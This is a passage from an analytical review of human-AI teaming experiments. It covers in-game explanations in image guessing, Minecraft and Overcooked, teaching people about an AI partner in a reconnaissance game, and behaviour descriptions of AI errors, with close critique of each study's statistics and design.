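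Clock differences between devices can also cause errors. In the bargaining game, points lost value by the second, and some participants' devices were out of sync with the server. Godazgar and colleagues had to remove 133 rounds with impossible point values, under a rule they had not planned in advance. It is safer to time everything on the server and decide beforehand which faults will void a game.

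Skill matters most in video games, where an experienced player with no understanding of the AI can easily beat a beginner who understands it well. One option is to admit only people who pass a skill test. That reduces the noise, but the results then apply only to people with similar skill. The test may also exclude the players with the most to gain, or those too busy with the controls to use what they know about the AI.

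It is usually better to keep everyone and balance the groups. Each person first takes a pretest, playing alone or with a simple scripted partner so that they learn nothing about the AI in the experiment. The experimenter sorts people into bands by score and randomly assigns them to conditions within each band. The pretest makes the session longer.

A study that compares AI teammates with human ones also needs to account for the AI's skill. The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes an experiment that matched the AI player's skill to the human players'. All-human teams still did better, apparently because people were better at reading and adjusting to their partner. Without the matching, the researchers could not have ruled out a difference in individual skill as the cause.

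### When to test understanding

If the same people play the game and take a test of understanding, the experimenter can see whether those who understand the AI better also score higher in the game. Testing separate people, as Paleja and colleagues did with their Minecraft task, keeps the test from disturbing play, but the experimenter can't compare each person's understanding with their game score.

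Testing players' understanding of the AI after the last game cannot disturb play, and each player's score can still be linked to their game results. But players learn about the AI as they play, so a high score may be a result of playing well rather than the reason for it. A reasonable compromise is to test everyone at the end and also test a randomly chosen part of each group just before the first game, without telling them the right answers. The early test measures what the lesson taught before play could add anything, and comparing players who took it with those who didn't shows whether taking it affected play.

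## Studies that explain the AI during play

An explanation that appears during a game can teach the player something about the AI that stays useful afterwards, or it can supply only what the player needs for the next move. Both can raise the team score, but a player who has only followed hints will be no better at predicting the AI when the hints stop. In a timed game, reading explanations also leaves less time to play.

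### Explanations in image guessing

Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, added explanations to a version of GuessWhich in which the player makes a single guess at the end. The explanations came in three forms:

- Attention maps highlighted the regions or objects that the AI weighted most heavily.
- Object lists named the things and the type of scene that the AI detected.
- Related answers showed how the AI answered five questions similar to the player's.

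In the free-choice version, about 60 people in six teams competed for cash prizes. They chose from 20 pictures and could request explanations. They lost one point for each question and two more for each explanation. Players won 47% of the 157 games in which they requested at least one explanation and 28% of the 49 in which they requested none (p = 0.019).

That gap is hard to interpret, because players decided for themselves when to ask for explanations. They used them in 61% of games in the first half and 91% in the second, so about 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half. The comparison is therefore largely between less practised and more practised players. The object lists and related answers also described the hidden picture itself, so a player who asked for them got extra clues and could win more often without understanding the AI any better.

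Ray and colleagues dealt with both problems in a controlled version. They decided when players saw explanations and showed them for every picture, so the display no longer singled out the hidden one. 69 online workers played 1,469 games with five pictures each. Each worker saw attention maps, related answers, both or neither. Those who got explanations alternated between five games without them and five with them.

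| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.9% | 66.7% | 1.8 points |
| Related answers | 64.5% | 71.5% | 6.9 points |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% | 5.8 points |
| All three groups | 64.3% | 69.3% | 5.0 points |

The overall gain is less certain than the published p-value of 0.0015 suggests. That p-value is for a larger difference, 8.1 points, which Ray and colleagues got by comparing the games with explanations to everyone's first five games, including those of workers who never saw an explanation. Those workers seem to have been weaker players from the start, since including them lowers the average for the first five games from 63.9% to 61.2%. If each game is treated as independent, the 5-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points even if the 1,469 games had been split evenly between the two groups.

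Attention maps alone made no significant difference, as in the 2018 prediction experiment. The related answers probably helped more because they showed how the AI would answer similar questions about each of the five pictures. This is the term P(answer | picture) in Bayes' rule, which players otherwise have to estimate. In one game, the AI's answer indicated a toilet. The fourth picture had the most obvious one, but the explanations suggested that the AI had mistaken a bathtub or sink in the fifth picture for a toilet. The player asked whether there was a sink, then correctly picked the fifth picture.

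The published averages suggest that this kind of help lasted only while the explanations were displayed. Assuming the sessions were equally long, players who had finished five games with explanations won about 65% of their next five without them, compared with 64% of their first five. Among those who had seen related answers, the win rate was slightly lower than at the start. Players who had learned much about the AI should have done better in the later games, although five games may be too few to learn from.

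### Correct and incorrect explanations

Explanations were particularly useful in games where the AI's answers were mostly wrong. In those games, players who saw at least one correct explanation won significantly more often than players without explanations (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped players recognize doubtful answers, so they asked follow-up questions and relied on the few answers that seemed sound.

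Explanations can reverse a player's choice, as in this invented example. Suppose a player has asked three yes/no questions and is choosing between two pictures. The AI answered two of the questions wrongly. The hidden picture fits only the right answer, and the other picture fits only the two wrong ones. A player who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right will favour the wrong picture by 4 to 1. If the explanations make the two wrong answers look like guesses (50% likely to be right) and the right answer look sound (95%), the player will favour the hidden picture by 19 to 1. If all three answers had been right, the player would have found the picture without any explanation.

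The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning, because the researchers sorted the games by explanation quality after they were played. The AI's explanations tended to be correct when its answers were (the correlation was 0.37 for related answers and 0.33 for attention maps). A game with a correct explanation therefore probably contained at least one useful answer, even if most of its answers were wrong, while a game without explanations might not have contained any.

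Players who got incorrect explanations won less often than players who got none. Independent workers rated how well the explanations fitted the question, the answer and the hidden picture. A wrong explanation may lead a player to reject a right answer. Correct explanations did not raise the win rate by themselves, except when they took the form of related answers.

Before players knew whether they had won, Ray and colleagues asked them to rate how helpful each explanation was. Players won significantly more often when they rated the explanations as helping a lot. But players who have already narrowed the choice to one picture may also give more generous ratings, so the ratings can't show that the explanations caused the wins. The study did not test understanding directly, for example by asking players to predict the AI's answers.

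### A robot that shows its rules

The Minecraft experiments measured both understanding and team performance. Paleja and colleagues compared three disples for a simulated robot that helps a person build a house. The first gave no explanation. The second gave short status messages, such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the robot's current job and "Human is Building" for what it inferred about the person. The third showed the robot's rules as a decision tree with two levels of questions and four possible outcomes, and highlighted the current branch. With every display, people could see the game from the robot's point of view.

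In study 1, the 48 viewers of recorded play answered the situation awareness questions with each display. In study 2, 30 other people built the house against the clock. They were 18 to 23 years old and had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each of them first built the house alone and then built it once with each display, in random order. Paleja and colleagues used the solo times to divide them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". The results, compared with no explanation, were:

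| Display | Comprehension (study 1) | Prediction (study 1) | Novices' building time (study 2) | Experts' building time (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status messages | Better | No significant gain | Faster | Slower, with both displays combined |
| Decision tree | Better | Better | No significant gain | Slower, with both displays combined |

The tree also produced better comprehension than the status messages, but novices were significantly faster with the status messages. This suggests that comprehension alone does not explain their speed.

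It is unclear how deeply participants in study 1 understood the robot. One question asked whether the robot took the amount of wood in the chest into account, and another asked what had to be true before it would mine cobblestone. A viewer who remembered the tree could answer both without working anything out from the robot's behaviour. That is still knowledge of the robot, but a player busy building may not have time to absorb it.

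As in other studies, ratings did not track performance. Participants in study 2 rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, and they felt closer to it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, though the tree had not made either group faster.

### Did the explanations cost too much attention?

Paleja and colleagues think experts slowed down because attending to the explanations hurt their performance more than the extra knowledge helped it. The robot was programmed to be cooperative, so experts may already have had a good idea of what it would do. Novices had more to learn and could take in a short phrase, but the tree may have been too much for them to follow.

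Some of the results fit this account. Half of the participants saw explanations of only the robot's own choices, and the other half also saw how it inferred what the person was doing. Experts who saw the fuller explanations took significantly longer than the other experts, as expected if reading takes time. But the two groups were different people and included 17 experts in total, so a few slow builders in one group could have produced much of the difference.

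Other results fit this account less well. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays on a standard workload questionnaire. People may not notice the effort of many short glances, so this doesn't refute the account, but a difference would have supported it. The researchers also relied on building times and questionnaires, which can't show how long anybody looked at the explanations.

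At least two other explanations are possible. First, experts had just built the whole house alone, so they may have had a good routine that the AI's explanations led them to change. Someone who learns from the tree how to make the robot chop wood might spend time steering it when building would have been more useful. Second, the status messages may have helped novices by saving attention, because reading "Mine Cobblestone" is quicker than watching the robot's view of the game to find out what it is doing. The viewers in study 1 had plenty of time to watch, so their answers would not have shown this benefit.

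Researchers can test whether a display takes people's attention away from the game by showing them a similar display with no useful information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, did this in Overcooked. They trained a separate model to predict an AI cook's next three actions and drew the predictions on the kitchen map, mostly as arrows. They divided 87 people into groups that saw these predictions, random predictions or none. Each person played ten 80-second games, one with each of two AI partners in each of five kitchens.

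The real predictions raised the team's reward significantly in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, one cook naturally fills the pots while the other serves, and their paths rarely cross, so players had little need to know the AI's next move. The random predictions did not significantly change the reward, which suggests that the display itself hindered players little.

This doesn't settle what happened in Minecraft. The arrows appeared where players were already looking, while the Minecraft explanations were in separate panels at the bottom of the screen. Wang and colleagues also ran their game at five steps a second, slower than an earlier Overcooked study, to give people more time. Players may have ignored the random arrows once they noticed the arrows were wrong, although their average satisfaction with them was still between 3 and 4 out of 7.

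People who saw the real predictions also said they could predict their partner better. They gave these ratings after games in which they could rely on the arrows for much of the predicting, and Wang and colleagues did not test them without the arrows. The experiment is good evidence that knowing an AI's next moves can improve a team's score, but not that people learned to work out those moves themselves.

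### Spoken explanations

Speech should help if the trouble is that people have to look away from the game. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared spoken messages, the same messages as text, and no messages in Overcooked. The AI partner chooses a small job, such as fetching an onion, and then works out the movements. The messages told the player what that job was, for example when the player was in the way or the AI changed what it was doing. Pilot players found constant messages overwhelming, so the researchers left at least six seconds between them.

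The 14 people without messages averaged 125 points over four games and the 24 with messages averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores with speech and text were similar, at 116 and 113, and so were workload ratings. So speech did not clearly remove any disadvantage of messages, but only ten people heard it. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that the study could reliably detect only large effects.

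The researchers put more weight on a trend towards faster improvement. People with messages gained 9.3 points per game, against 4.6 for people without them (p = 0.087). The researchers suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the AI even if they don't help immediately. But judging from the averages, the people with messages started much lower, at about 100 points in the first game compared with 118, and had nearly caught up by the fourth, at about 128 compared with 132. The messages may have distracted them at first and then become easier to use. The groups may also have differed in skill, which would leave the weaker one with more room to improve. Four games were too few to show whether people with messages would eventually have moved ahead.

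The one clear effect of speech was to make people feel less attached to their partner. Listeners rated their bond with the AI at an average of 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for readers and 4.7 for people who got no messages. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the AI not doing what it said it would. It chose its job again at every step, so it could announce one job and immediately switch to another. One participant who read the messages complained that the AI "kept saying it was going to do A and then did B or C".

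Listeners could hardly miss these reversals, but another reader did not notice the messages until the last game. The quality of the computer voices also varied between browsers, so poor speech may have contributed. If the account is right, though, the messages accurately reported the AI's current choice but did not reliably predict its next actions. A person who planned around them could do worse than someone who just watched the AI move.

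### Who benefits, and from how much detail?

The Minecraft results suggest that an explanation should suit the player's experience, but they are weak evidence for a general rule. Paleja and colleagues divided the players into experts and novices after collecting the data. They based the split on solo building times, so the team results did not determine who went into which group. But with 30 people, moving the boundary slightly could change the result, and the researchers could also have chosen not to split the group. The slowdown among experts has a p-value of about 0.04, so a different choice could have made it statistically insignificant. A stronger test would treat solo time as a continuous measure and follow a plan made in advance to check whether faster players benefit less.

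Even the "novices" knew the controls, so the results don't cover people who are still learning to play. Those people may need an explanation the most, or they may have no attention to spare for it.

Zhou (2023) tested whether experienced players benefit from more detailed explanations in *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, 42 people worked with an AI to clear obstacles and carry victims to safety. Each person played once with short messages and once with longer ones, in random order. The short messages described what the AI had found and what it suggested doing, such as removing a large rock together. The longer messages added whether the AI could do the job alone, how many seconds cooperating would save, and what the AI would do next.

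The amount of detail had no significant effect on the team score (p = 0.957), workload, trust or satisfaction with the messages. Zhou grouped the participants by how often they played video games and their score in a practice task, which gave 14 beginners, 16 intermediate players and 12 experts. The effect of detail on the team score did not differ significantly between these groups (p = 0.409).

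This does not directly contradict the Minecraft study, because everyone in the thesis experiment received explanations, so it could not show whether experts would have done better without any. The groups were also small, and someone who often plays other video games is a different kind of expert from someone who builds quickly in Minecraft. The longer messages may not have taught people much, since a tutorial had already covered the AI's abilities. People could also do much of the work alone, which gave them less reason to care why the AI acted as it did.

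The preference figures in Zhou's thesis are inconsistent. Zhou reports that only a sixth of all participants preferred the longer messages, but also that half of the intermediate players and 58% of the experts did. Those two groups alone would include 15 people who preferred the longer messages, more than a third of all participants. The figures are therefore not a good guide to whether experienced players want more detail.

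### Showing people what the AI infers about them

The largest of these experiments found almost no effect. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), Amitai, Mirsky and Amir analysed data from 279 people who played a tool-fetching game. The person walks to one of four numbered stations, and the AI has to work out which one from the person's movements and bring the right tool. The score is the number of steps until the AI arrives at the station with the tool, so lower is better.

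The AI starts with several possible stations. Whenever the person moves away from one of them, the AI multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two equally likely stations, for example, one step away from station B leaves A at 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. When two routes are equally short, a person can therefore help by choosing the one that rules out the wrong stations earlier.

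Amitai and colleagues compared three groups of participants. One group could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, one could see them by pressing a button, and one never saw them. The groups did not differ significantly in steps (p = 0.965), time (p = 0.928) or workload (p = 0.235). If the groups were about equal in size, the statistics imply that their average numbers of steps differed by at most 0.04 standard deviations, give or take about 0.29. Unlike the smaller studies, this one makes a moderate benefit unlikely, at least in this game.

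The researchers suggest that the display may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments, which an overall workload rating would miss. A simpler possibility is that players did not need the display. The AI's movements already revealed much of what it had inferred, and most participants in all three groups noticed that it responded to their direction. A player who knows this can choose an informative route without seeing the list of stations. In that case, even an accurate, easy-to-read display would make no difference to the score.

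The paper's title also says that sharing the AI's beliefs "Boosts Collaboration Perception", but satisfaction scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). The claim rests on written comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one researcher checked. In the group that never saw the AI's beliefs, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour. In the group that always saw them, 49% described deliberately trying to influence it. These comments suggest that the display may have changed how people thought about the game, but they don't measure whether people predicted the AI more accurately.

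### Letting people change the AI's rules

If reading during play is the main obstacle, people could read between games instead. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50-person Overcooked study of this approach. Some participants could see their AI partner's decision tree and edit it after a game. The game advanced one turn at a time, so the AI could not win points through speed alone.

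Cooperation could raise scores considerably. In one kitchen, two scripted cooks scored 408 points when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. People who could edit their partner's tree did better than people whose partner's tree was readable but not editable. But teams did better with partners that had no readable rules, and every kind of trained partner did worse than a simple cooperative script.

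The partners with readable rules were harder to train, so a lower score with them doesn't mean that reading the rules was useless. The gain from editing may have come from people understanding their partner better after working on its rules, or just from turning a poor partner into a better one. To find out which, an experimenter could give the same edited partner to two groups and show its rules to only one of them.

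## Studies that teach people about the AI before or between games

People who learn about an AI before a game can give their full attention to playing, but they have to remember what they learned and see how to use it. The reconnaissance study by Bowers and colleagues tests this approach most directly. It compared two ways of teaching people about an AI partner with no teaching, and found that teaching changed how people played but not their scores.

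### A document, a practice round or neither

The dangerous job in this game is identifying a hostile target's weapons, and the AI's aircraft can take more damage than the person's. The AI follows fixed rules.

Bowers and colleagues recruited 60 people at a university, nearly all of them regular gamers now or in the past, and put 20 in each of three groups:

- The document group read six pages about the AI. They covered how it plans its path and chooses targets, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details such as what information it receives.
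- The practice group flew a training round with the AI and could try out commands without risk.
- The control group heard only that the AI would help with the search and how to give it commands.

The document and control groups also flew a training round, but without the AI. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes with it, on the same four maps, and took a three-question quiz about the AI at the end.

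| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score per round | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Standard deviation | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Mean quiz score (out of 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Correct: does it prefer a distant cluster or one nearby target? | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| Correct: does it stop for targets on its way to an area? | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Correct: does it favour an area with six more targets than the others? | 30% | 45% | 47% |

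The highest and lowest mean scores differ by 20 points, the value of two targets, but with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate gain or loss. The informed groups did slightly better on the quiz, but not significantly (p = 0.37).

The document and the practice round may still have taught people something. By the time of the quiz, the control group had also played with the AI for 16 minutes, so any early advantage had had time to shrink. In addition, none of the three quiz questions covered the fact that had the most effect on how people played, which was that the AI's aircraft can withstand more damage.

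The question about areas had especially little to do with playing the game, so a player could get it wrong and still know everything useful about the AI. The AI favours an area only if that area has at least seven more targets than the next one. Most participants said in interviews that the formulas behind such choices were too complex to use during the game. The rule also applies only when the AI chooses its own area, and all three groups spent more than 70% of their time in a mode where the person sets the AI's priorities.

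### Giving the AI the dangerous work

The teaching most clearly affected who identified the weapons. Both informed groups were more likely than the control group to give the AI this job (p = 0.021) and less likely to have it look only for targets (p = 0.0007). The document group also left a larger share of the weapons to the AI. That difference was significant in the first two rounds (p = 0.02) but not over all four (p = 0.115), because the control group had begun to work out the same strategy.

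So the teaching mainly saved people time. Someone who reads that the AI's aircraft is tougher can use that in the first round, while someone in the control group has to work it out by seeing the AI fly through weapon range and survive. That head start could matter a lot in a single four-minute mission but might make little difference over twenty.

Eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use the document. This may be why the readers' scores rose more steadily than the other two groups' and were the highest in the last round. Bowers and colleagues do not report a test of the last-round difference, so it could be due to chance. However, an average over all four rounds would partly hide a late benefit.

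### A safe plan worth 1,300 points

Because of the scoring rules, a sensible shift in strategy did not change the average score. Identifying all the targets earns 600 points, and keeping all ten of the person's health points earns another 700. A player who stays out of weapon range, identifies targets and sends the AI after the weapons can therefore expect about 1,300 points, plus 5 for each weapon the AI identifies. Most people who played this way were in the document group.

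The plan rules out the time bonus of 15 points a second, however. A team gets it only if it has identified every target and every weapon, and the AI can't identify all the weapons in four minutes by itself. To finish early, the person has to identify some of them and risk damage. Compared with the safe plan, this changes the score by

15t + 5w − 70h

where t is the number of seconds left at the end, w is the number of extra weapons the team identifies and h is the number of health points the person loses. Ignoring the small payment for weapons, each lost health point costs as much as finishing nearly five seconds earlier would earn. Three invented rounds show how much the result can vary:

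| How the round goes | t | w | h | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Risky plan, team finishes a minute early | 60 | 10 | 4 | 1,970 |
| Risky plan, team barely finishes | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1,080 |
| Risky plan, team runs out of time | 0 | 8 | 6 | 920 |

If the three risky outcomes were equally likely, the risky plan would average 1,323 points, almost the same as the safe one. The real scores look similar. Many players who took risks lost more points to damage than they gained by saving time, but the best players kept most of their health and finished early. One team finished with 84 seconds left and earned 1,260 points from time alone, nearly as much as the safe plan's total. A player who lost the aircraft forfeited all 700 health points and received a 400-point penalty.

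This would explain why the document group's scores varied least, with a standard deviation of 140 against 236 and 253 in the other groups. Even that difference was not significant (p = 0.184), so what people did supports the explanation better than their scores do.

Bowers and colleagues think the document made people fixate on the safe plan. The pay supports this, because the top 20% of participants received a 25% bonus, and a steady 1,300 points was too close to the average to give players a good chance of winning it. Playing safe was still reasonable for players who cared about their average score or doubted that they could dodge weapons well enough. But the cautious players may have missed that the AI could not finish the weapons alone. A document could say this directly and explain when it is worth helping.

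The document group used the information to change its strategy, but its average score didn't rise because the scoring rules cancelled out the benefit. With a smaller time bonus, the same change in play might have put this group ahead.

How much people controlled the AI also made little difference to the score. Some participants gave it no commands in four rounds, and others steered it constantly. Seven steered it so much that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed rounds. If a team can do about as well by leaving the AI alone as by directing it, knowing how to direct it better has limited value.

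### What people learned from reading and from practice

Reading gave people a better idea of how the AI works. When interviewers asked them to describe it, eight people in the document group repeatedly explained its actions by its internal processes, compared with four in the other two groups combined. People in the practice group mostly described what it did. Both kinds of knowledge can be useful. Nine of the 13 participants who said it helped to know the AI's strengths and weaknesses were in the document group. Of the 23 who valued knowing how it makes decisions, 16 were in the other two groups and must have learned this by watching it.

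People who practiced were more willing to let the AI act alone. Eight people in the practice group called its automatic mode effective, compared with two in the other groups, and the practice group used that mode most in the early rounds. Six people in the document and control groups said they avoided it because they didn't understand it and did not want to experiment when points were at stake. The training round had let the practice group make mistakes without losing points. The six-page document described the automatic mode, but its readers used that mode least and steered the AI by hand most.

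However, the practice group reported significantly more effort and frustration than the others. The reason isn't clear. Across all participants, frustration was higher among those who identified more weapons themselves, took more damage or finished early, so it may have come from riskier play rather than from the training.

The quiz results don't establish which method teaches more, because the two groups had nearly identical totals. Practice looks better on path planning, but the difference is about one person. The practice round also gave people no feedback on predictions, unlike the training that taught people to predict a question-answering model. Players might watch the AI fly to a target without predicting where it would go next.

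People's prior beliefs may also have affected what they learned from the teaching. In the informed groups, participants with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 on the quiz and those without averaged 2.11. In the control group, the experienced participants scored higher, at 1.69 versus 1.14 (p = 0.11). Bowers and colleagues suggest that experienced participants relied on assumptions about rule-based systems that didn't hold for this one. People without such experience also had misconceptions, such as believing that every machine-learning system keeps learning as it runs. These subgroups are small, but a document could list things the AI does not do with little extra effort.

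Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured training and free experimentation. This is reasonable because the two methods helped with different things, but none of their groups received both.

### Reading and editing the AI's rules

Teaching people between rounds has an advantage over a document read in advance, because by then they have seen the AI play and know what puzzled them. In the Overcooked study by Paleja and colleagues, people saw their AI partner's rules between rounds, and some could also change them.

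The 50 participants, mostly engineering students, played four rounds in each of two kitchens and tried to get their best score in the last round. One was a divided kitchen, where neither cook can make soup alone. In the other, the optional kitchen, each cook can work alone, but soups that combine onions and tomatoes earn more, and the cooks can make them by sharing ingredients across a counter. There were ten people in each of five groups:

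| Group | Between rounds | Partner at the start | Training score, divided kitchen | Training score, optional kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The person changes the AI's rules and sees the result | Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Retrain | The AI retrains for five minutes and the person sees its new rules | Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Read | The person sees the AI's rules | Decision tree | 315 | 171 |
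| Hidden tree | A pause | The same decision tree | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network | A pause | Neural network | 403 | 295 |

The training scores come from games in which each AI played with an artificial partner, before any participant met it. Paleja and colleagues present the human teams' scores as charts and report which differences were significant. Using each person's best score from the four rounds, the main comparisons came out as follows:

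| Comparison | What differs | Divided kitchen | Optional kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and hidden tree | Whether people see the rules | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Edit and read | Whether people can change the rules | No significant difference | Editing better |
| Neural network and hidden tree | Which AI people play with | Neural network better | Neural network better |
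| Neural network and edit | The AI, and whether people can see and change its rules | Neural network better | No significant difference |

The retraining group did not score significantly better than the read or hidden-tree groups in either kitchen. The AI had little chance to learn in five minutes, and the researchers kept the old version whenever retraining made it worse.

The neural network played better than the tree, so this study doesn't show that opaque partners are better than readable ones. In training, the network scored 28% more than the tree in the divided kitchen and 72% more in the optional one. People with the hidden tree also had an opaque partner, and they too did worse than those with the neural network. For the group that could read the tree to catch up, seeing the rules would have had to add about 88 points in one kitchen and 124 in the other. Paleja and colleagues call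 this gap in skill a confound in their conference slides.

Only the comparison between the read and hidden-tree groups isolates the effect of information, because both groups had the same AI. It found no benefit, but the test was weak. With ten people per group, even a simple comparison would need a true difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

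The trees were also short. The researchers trained trees with 256 possible outcomes, then removed the branches that the AI could never reach, which left two outcomes in the divided kitchen and three in the optional one. A tree with two outcomes contains a single yes/no question, which a player could probably guess after watching for a round or two. Each outcome was a list of jobs with probabilities, such as fetching an onion or putting down an ingredient, and the AI picked among them at random, so even someone who had memorised the tree could not be sure what the AI would do next. Paleja and colleagues tried trees with one fixed job per outcome, which would have been easier to predict, but these did not perform as well. They did not test how well participants understood the AI, so it is unknown whether those who could read the tree knew any more about the AI than those who could not.

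### What editing added

In the optional kitchen, the editors did significantly better than the read, retraining and hidden-tree groups. In the last round alone, they were significantly ahead of the read group but not the other two.

The editors could add, remove or change questions in the tree, and change the jobs and their probabilities. Their trees could have up to 16 outcomes, so they had room to replace the AI's two or three rules with something much more useful. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, a thesis that covers the same experiment, Paleja (2023) cautions that editing gives people an extra ability as well as information.

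The difference between the kitchens fits the idea that people were mostly repairing a weak partner. The tree was far worse than the neural network in the optional kitchen, so there was more to repair. In the divided kitchen, the editors' scores dropped after the first round and then began to recover. Paleja and colleagues compare this with a model of human teams in which performance falls while members work out their roles, but people's first edits may simply have made the AI worse. By the third and fourth rounds, several editors had scored higher than anyone with the neural network. This suggests that some people could do very well with this tool, even though the group did not.

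Familiarity with decision trees seems to have helped, as people who knew more about them improved more in the optional kitchen (p < 0.01) and scored higher in its last round. Ratings of the editing tool averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, so some people found it easy and others nearly unusable. Paleja's thesis reports that extroverts and experienced gamers built better partners, but the 2024 paper found no significant effect of gaming experience on last-round scores. I would not put much weight on either result because there were so few people in each group.

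### The scripted cooks

The best score in the optional kitchen was 408, from a pair of scripted cooks who shared ingredients to make the more valuable mixed soups. That was a third more than the 306 scored by the scripted pair who worked separately. None of the five groups of people came close to 408.

The comparison needs some care because no participant played with either script. In the 408-point pair, both cooks followed the same plan perfectly from the first step. A person who joined the cooperative script without knowing its plan might have scored much less. Pairing every player with the cooperative script and explaining its plan to only half of them, in a sentence or two, would be a good test of whether understanding helps.

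Comparison with the scripted cooks shows that the trained agents had not learned to cooperate. In training, the neural network scored 295, about as much as the scripted cooks who worked alone, and people who played with it could not do much better than 306. The researchers blame its training partners, about a third of which acted completely at random. An AI that often has a useless partner learns to do everything itself. A player who understood this would also work alone, and the team would still score about 100 points less than it could by cooperating.

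A demonstration with another publicly available AI is a starker example. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the sensible plan is to hand ingredients across the middle counter. When a person tried this, the AI froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. By trial and error, the researchers found that the AI's strategy relied on both cooks carrying their own ingredients clockwise around the ring. When the person did that, the team scored 40. This was a case study rather than an experiment, but in it, knowledge of the AI clearly raised the score by leading the person to adopt a poor plan that the AI could follow.

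### Telling people where an AI fails

Results look more encouraging in a study where the AI gave advice. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people which kinds of case an AI often gets wrong. These "behaviour descriptions" describe how the AI tends to perform on a type of case, not why it gave an answer.

The researchers recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked without an AI, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers with notes about the AI's accuracy on certain types of item. Everyone judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors, and told people it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten items from two problem groups,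 such as hotel reviews of under 50 words or photographs of two similar woodpeckers. Its actual accuracy was therefore 73%. The notes appeared next to the ten problem items and said, for example, that the model was 20% accurate for this type of item.

People with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate than people without an AI on the reviews (p < 0.001) and the birds (p = 0.048). On the birds they were also more accurate than the AI alone, which is complementary performance. The difference on the satellite images was not significant, probably because people got about 90% right without help.

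These comparisons measure the benefit of the AI and the notes together. Comparing people who had both with people who had only the AI shows what the notes added, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups in any of the three tasks. Bowers and colleagues' control group also had an AI partner, so it corresponds to the people who had the AI without notes. Compared on this basis, the two studies disagree much less than their headline results suggest.

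The notes did help with one of the problem groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people who had no AI, because they trusted it when it confused the two species. With the notes, people were significantly more accurate than with the AI alone. A note that the AI confuses two species also suggests what the right answer might be, so it can help people both to reject a wrong answer (f in the earlier formula for team accuracy) and to replace it with the right one (w).

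On the hotel reviews, people had an easy way to use the notes but failed to do so. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on all ten problem reviews would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People with the notes did no better on the problem reviews than the other groups, and their overall accuracy stayed below the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A note that said "choose the opposite" might have worked better.

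Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes also helped indirectly, by making people more willing to trust the AI on items without a note. This is plausible, since a warning on some items implies that the AI is reliable on the rest. But Cabrera and colleagues do not report a significant difference on the items without notes between people who had the notes and people who had only the AI, and ratings of trust did not differ significantly either.

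Three features of this study made it easier for knowledge to help than in the two games. The notes appeared when people needed them, so nobody had to remember a document or recognise a problem case. Seven of the AI's eight errors were in the items with notes, whereas most real systems' errors are much harder to group. People could also replace a wrong answer without a penalty. In the games, however, an Overcooked player who learns that the AI is bad at a job still has to share a kitchen with it, and a pilot who wants the time bonus has to risk losing health.

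Cabrera and colleagues also looked for signs of learning over the 30 items. People with the notes improved significantly, by about 0.6 percentage points per item on the reviews and about 0.3 on the birds. But the notes stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have been learning to recognize when the AI fails or just getting better at using the notes. Removing the notes for the last ten items would have distinguished the two.

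## Studies of understanding gained in word and card games

People also learn about an AI partner by playing with it, without any lesson or explanation. It is then hard to tell whether better understanding led to better play or the other way round.

### Guessing words with WordBot

Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, studied a word game called Passcode. One player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other tries to guess it. The guesser must guess after every hint, according to *Passcode*, a demonstration of the game by Gero, Ruis and colleagues. In the study, the researchers' AI, WordBot, gave the hints. It was a neural network trained on people's word associations and then by reinforcement learning, and it could draw on a database of common-sense facts.

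To judge whether players understood WordBot, the researchers first had to find out how it behaved. They analysed the hints it actually gave, because its design was a poor guide to them. For example, the database contained a lot about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but WordBot's hints for "paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

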